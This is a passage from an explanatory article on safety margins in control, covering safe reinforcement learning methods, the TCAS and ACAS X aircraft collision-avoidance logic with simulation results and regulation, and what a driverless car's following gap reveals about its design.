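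The best horizon was 25 time steps, or half a second. With 50 steps the filter became too cautious, and the robot sometimes succeeded less often. Ju and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning long-range predictions, but some of the caution would have remained even with perfect predictions. If a robot has a 3% chance of falling in any half second, its chance of staying up is 97% over half a second, which meets a 95% threshold, but only 94% over a full second, so the filter intervenes. Lengthening the horizon without lowering the threshold therefore tightens the limit.

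### Margins that shrink with learning

A better backup policy and training with the filter in place both reduce excess caution. More data can also reduce it if the caution comes from uncertainty about the dynamics.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies a back-off to the budget of a constrained MDP. The agent samples a set of possible models of its environment and looks for a policy whose expected safety cost stays under the tightened budget in all of them. After each episode, it restricts the models to the range that the data still allow. As the models become more alike, policies that once looked too risky become available.

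On two simulated balancing tasks, the agent stayed within its budget throughout learning, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded the budget on both. Vignola and colleagues also trained a model race car to drive round a stack of tyres, starting from a policy learned from recorded drives. The car improved on that policy and stayed within its budget, while the version that checked only the average model had higher safety costs during training. They trained each version only three times. The safety cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so the budget limits hard crashes more than light contact. The theoretical guarantee covers only the expected total cost.

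The amount by which they tighten the budget is

$$\zeta\sqrt n\,\frac{T^2c_{\max}}{s},$$

where $\zeta$ is the largest error of the best sampled model, $n$ the number of state variables, $T$ the number of steps, $c_{\max}$ the highest safety cost of a step and $s$ the standard deviation of the transition noise. The noise is in the denominator, so more noise means *less* tightening. The formula covers only the error in the model, and strong gusts make the outcomes of two slightly different models harder to tell apart. The expected cost under each model already includes the danger from the gusts themselves.

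The formula is too strict to follow literally. With four state variables and a hundred steps, keeping the tightening to 1% of the highest possible cost would require a sampled model accurate to within 1/20,000 of the noise's standard deviation. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer models than the theory requires were enough in practice.

A cautious agent avoids unfamiliar states, so even as it gathers more data, it may never learn that some of them are safe. Vignola and colleagues therefore require each new policy to visit enough uncertain states, as long as it stays within the safety budget.

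*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) compares two plans. The optimistic plan assumes the most favourable dynamics consistent with the data, and indicates how much reward may still be available. The pessimistic plan must stay within every limit, and end in a region already known to be safe, under all dynamics consistent with the data. The system keeps exploring while the gap between the two rewards is large, but it carries out only plans that meet the pessimistic plan's requirements. It doesn't need to return to a starting point between attempts.

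Experiments in simulated car racing and drone flight measured the total reward each controller lost relative to one given the true dynamics from the start. The proposed method lost about a tenth as much as either a controller that never learned or one that explored first and pursued the task afterwards.

Their guarantee applies to every state the system passes through, with high probability, provided that the disturbances are bounded. The tolerance to which the system can learn its safe policies cannot go below an amount proportional to the largest disturbance, so part of the safety margin is permanent. Noise also delays the approach to that limit, which prolongs the temporary part of the margin. In the worst case, the number of measurements needed grows at least in proportion to the variance of the noise, and halving the tolerated loss of reward at least quadruples that number.

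Some safe policies stay out of reach however long the system learns. Both methods are guaranteed to find a policy only if they can reach it by gradual, safe changes from one already considered safe. If a car starts with a safe route to the left of an obstacle, and every route in between hits the obstacle, the car may never try passing on the right.

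## Margins in aircraft collision avoidance and driverless cars

Large airliners carry TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. Too wide a margin causes needless instructions, which can send an aircraft towards a third one, and pilots who get too many may stop obeying them. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that most TCAS instructions in the United States came during normal, safe flight. About half involved aircraft that were deliberately passing 500 feet above or below each other in good visibility.

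Engineers wrote the TCAS logic by hand. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and alerts if the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance are both small. Its successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), instead looks up the best action in a table that a computer optimised for random movements.

### Computing when to alert

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes a research prototype of this logic. The hazard is a near-collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In the simplest version, the aircraft approach head-on and the state has five variables: the difference in height, the two vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and the current instruction.

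Each second, both aircraft receive a random vertical acceleration with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. The pilot starts to respond five seconds after the first instruction, and the model switches off the random accelerations for the pilot's own aircraft until that aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. A later version also makes the delay random, with a one-in-six chance each second that the pilot starts to respond.

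| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near-collision | 1 |
| First instruction | 0.01 |
| Stronger instruction in the same direction | 0.009 |
| Reversed instruction | 0.01 |
| Each second without an instruction | −0.0001 |

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos admit they chose these costs somewhat arbitrarily. The objective is risk-neutral, so the prototype's caution comes from the noise and the ratio between the costs. An instruction is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than about one percentage point compared with never alerting.

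Dynamic programming computes the expected costs for 8.7 million states in less than a minute on one processor core, so the system only has to look them up in flight. Fifteen seconds into one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for an instruction to descend, 0.013 for waiting and 0.020 for an instruction to climb, so the prototype issued the instruction to descend. The aircraft passed 396 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS first issued an instruction to climb, then reversed it, and the aircraft passed with 94 feet between them.

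### How noise changes the alert

Suppose that two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same height and nothing is random. After the five-second delay, a pilot who accelerates at a quarter of gravity to 1,500 feet per minute needs another 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. The best noise-free logic would therefore issue its alert about 11 seconds before the closest approach. If an alert comes earlier, the extra time is a safety margin.

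Random acceleration produces a spread of possible miss distances centred on the projected one. The next table gives the probability of a near-collision 20 seconds ahead if nobody intervenes, for two levels of random acceleration. The calculation leaves out the model's cap on vertical speed.

| Projected vertical miss (feet) | Standard deviation of 3 ft/s² | Standard deviation of 6 ft/s² |
|---|---|---|
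| 0 | 35% | 18% |
| 500 | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | 1.4% |

More noise strengthens the case for alerting when the aircraft seem likely to miss each other and weakens it when they seem likely to collide. If the model assumes too much noise, aircraft begin to look dangerous even when they are 1,000 feet apart, a normal separation under air traffic control.

Even after the danger exceeds one percentage point, the logic often waits because it can still alert later. Waiting is most useful when the other aircraft is at nearly the same height and plenty of time remains, because noise will probably carry it above or below, and an early instruction might send the pilot the wrong way. Kappen's walker stays between two openings for the same reason. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since TCAS has nothing like it.

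To isolate the effect of the noise model, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos kept the simulated aircraft's random accelerations at 8 feet per second squared and varied only the level assumed in the logic, from 0 to 15. Higher assumed noise produced more alerts and fewer near-collisions. Near-collisions were already close to their minimum when the assumed level matched the simulated one, so assuming more noise than that mostly added alerts.

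Researchers also tried judging each action by its outcome under the worst of three noise levels, a form of robust control. They tested an early version of the logic, which handled sideways movement crudely, on encounters modelled on nine months of radar records. Near-collisions fell from 875 to 295 per million encounters, while the share of encounters with an alert rose from 93% to 96%. The rise in alerts was small only because this version already alerted in almost every encounter.

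### Comparison with TCAS

The table compares the prototype with TCAS in three sets of simulations. The first uses the head-on version, and the other two use a later version that models sideways movement properly.

| Simulated encounters | Near-collisions per million, prototype | Near-collisions per million, TCAS | Encounters with an alert, prototype | Encounters with an alert, TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
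| Head-on, perfect sensors | 3 | 169 | 69% | 99% |
| Based on radar records, perfect sensors | 61 | 154 | 12% | 47% |
| Based on radar records, realistic sensors | 70 | 143 | 20% | 50% |

The head-on test overstates the prototype's safety advantage, because the simulated aircraft move exactly as its model assumes. The advantage shrinks from a factor of more than fifty to about two on encounters based on radar records. Realistic errors in sensing the other aircraft's position hardly changed the prototype's number of near-collisions but raised the share of encounters with alerts from 12% to 20%.

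By 2012 a team of specialists had tuned the ACAS X logic through six rounds of simulation, changing it whenever they disliked its behaviour. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that TCAS left 9.0% of the near-collision risk that aircraft would face without a collision avoidance system, while ACAS X left 4.8%. ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts overall.

ACAS X did worse than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways, issuing over a third more alerts. Kochenderfer and colleagues attribute this to the model, which did not represent such approaches. Aircraft on these approaches fly close together on purpose, and treating their future paths as more random than they are makes the margin too wide. A higher alert cost would reduce these alerts but also reduce protection everywhere else. A separate variant, ACAS Xo, handles such operations.

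If engineers tune the settings until experts find the alerts acceptable, the costs partly reflect the experts' opinion about the margin. The published ratio of 100 to 1 between the cost of a near-collision and the cost of an alert is therefore not a measurement of how bad each one is.

### In service, with a limit set by hand

Europe allows the airliner version, ACAS Xa, but does not require it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) requires turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5.7 tonnes or may carry more than 19 passengers to have either ACAS Xa or the current version of TCAS. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, had considered a mandate and rejected it. Its assessment in *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024) is more modest than the early simulations might suggest. It found that the benefits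 are mostly operational and that the overall improvement over TCAS was not well enough proven to justify forcing airlines to switch.

FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that US regulators also permit ACAS X. Interest in it grew after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. But ACAS Xa would not have told the airliner's pilots to climb or descend, because both it and TCAS suppress such instructions at low altitude. Neal Suchy, who manages the US TCAS programme, told investigators that either system would have given only a traffic warning. In a simulation of the accident, ACAS Xr, a prototype for helicopters, would have warned the helicopter's crew 73 seconds before the collision.

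Below the cut-off, the optimised table has no effect on the pilots' instructions. As an alternative, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos had suggested adding height above terrain to the state and attaching a large penalty to descending when low. The logic could then weigh the risk of hitting the ground against the risk of hitting the other aircraft, but engineers would have to trust the model at low altitude, where errors leave the least room for recovery.

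In November 2026, US lawmakers agreed in principle on a different remedy, which would require many aircraft to carry receivers that show crews the traffic around them (UA.News, *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment*, 2026). The receivers would reduce pilots' uncertainty without changing the cut-off.

### What a driverless car's gap can reveal

An outsider can trace the ACAS X prototype's caution to its noise model and cost function, and its lack of alerts at low altitude to a fixed rule. Manufacturers of driverless cars do not publish their full objectives, so an observer can only infer them from the gaps the cars keep and the speeds they drive.

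Suppose a driverless car follows another at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour) and reacts in 0.8 seconds. If both cars always braked equally hard, a gap of 20 metres would be enough. The observer measures 35 metres, which leaves a margin of 15 metres. The next table shows four invented designs that would all produce this gap. The gap the car needs in an emergency stop varies around 20 metres, with the standard deviation shown. The first two designs penalise a collision as much as 10,000 metres of extra gap.

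| Design | Standard deviation of the distance needed (m) | Chance of a collision per emergency stop | Gap if the standard deviation doubles (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 4.0 | 1 in 10,000 | 48 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 3.1 | 1 in 1.6 million | 49 |
| Limit of 0.1% on the risk of collision | 4.8 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| Fixed gap of 35 metres | Any | Depends on the noise | 35 |

As with the walker behind a fence, a change in the noise, such as rain making braking less predictable, could reveal which design uses a fixed gap. It would hardly distinguish the other three designs, because their gaps would still be within two metres of one another. Even the fixed gap has several possible origins, such as a traffic rule, an engineer's choice or passengers' comfort.

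The collision column shows why crash rates are a poor substitute for measuring the gap. Three of these cars keep the same margin, yet one crashes 1,600 times as often as another. A car that reacts in 0.3 seconds instead of 0.8 needs 12.5 metres less room, so it could follow more closely than a human driver and still hit the car ahead less often. Crash rates also depend on where and when a car drives and on what other drivers do.

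The gaps kept by driverless cars and human drivers should be compared on similar roads at similar speeds, since a fleet that mostly drives on slow city streets will keep shorter gaps in metres than motorway traffic. Other drivers also respond to the gap. If they merge into any space longer than 40 metres, a car that aims for 50 will rarely keep that gap, and its average gap will make it look less cautious than it is.

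The most obvious risk of cautious driving is being struck from behind, but this risk depends on the form the caution takes. Suppose the car ahead brakes to a stop at 8 metres per second squared. With a gap of 20 metres, the driverless car has to brake just as hard, but with a gap of 35 metres it can brake at 5.8 metres per second squared, which gives the driver behind more time. A long gap can therefore help prevent both front and rear collisions.

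Braking hard for something that may be only a plastic bag can cause a collision from behind. If the chance of such a collision is 1%, and it is a tenth as bad as hitting a real obstacle, a risk-neutral car should brake hard whenever the chance of a real obstacle exceeds 0.1%. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 hard stops would be unnecessary, and about ten would cause a collision from behind.

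A car that minimised CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes would use the same threshold, because that objective multiplies both small risks by 20. The ten collisions therefore do not show that the car was too cautious about obstacles. A better camera would change the number of collisions more than a change in risk aversion would, because a car that can recognise a plastic bag does not need to brake for it.
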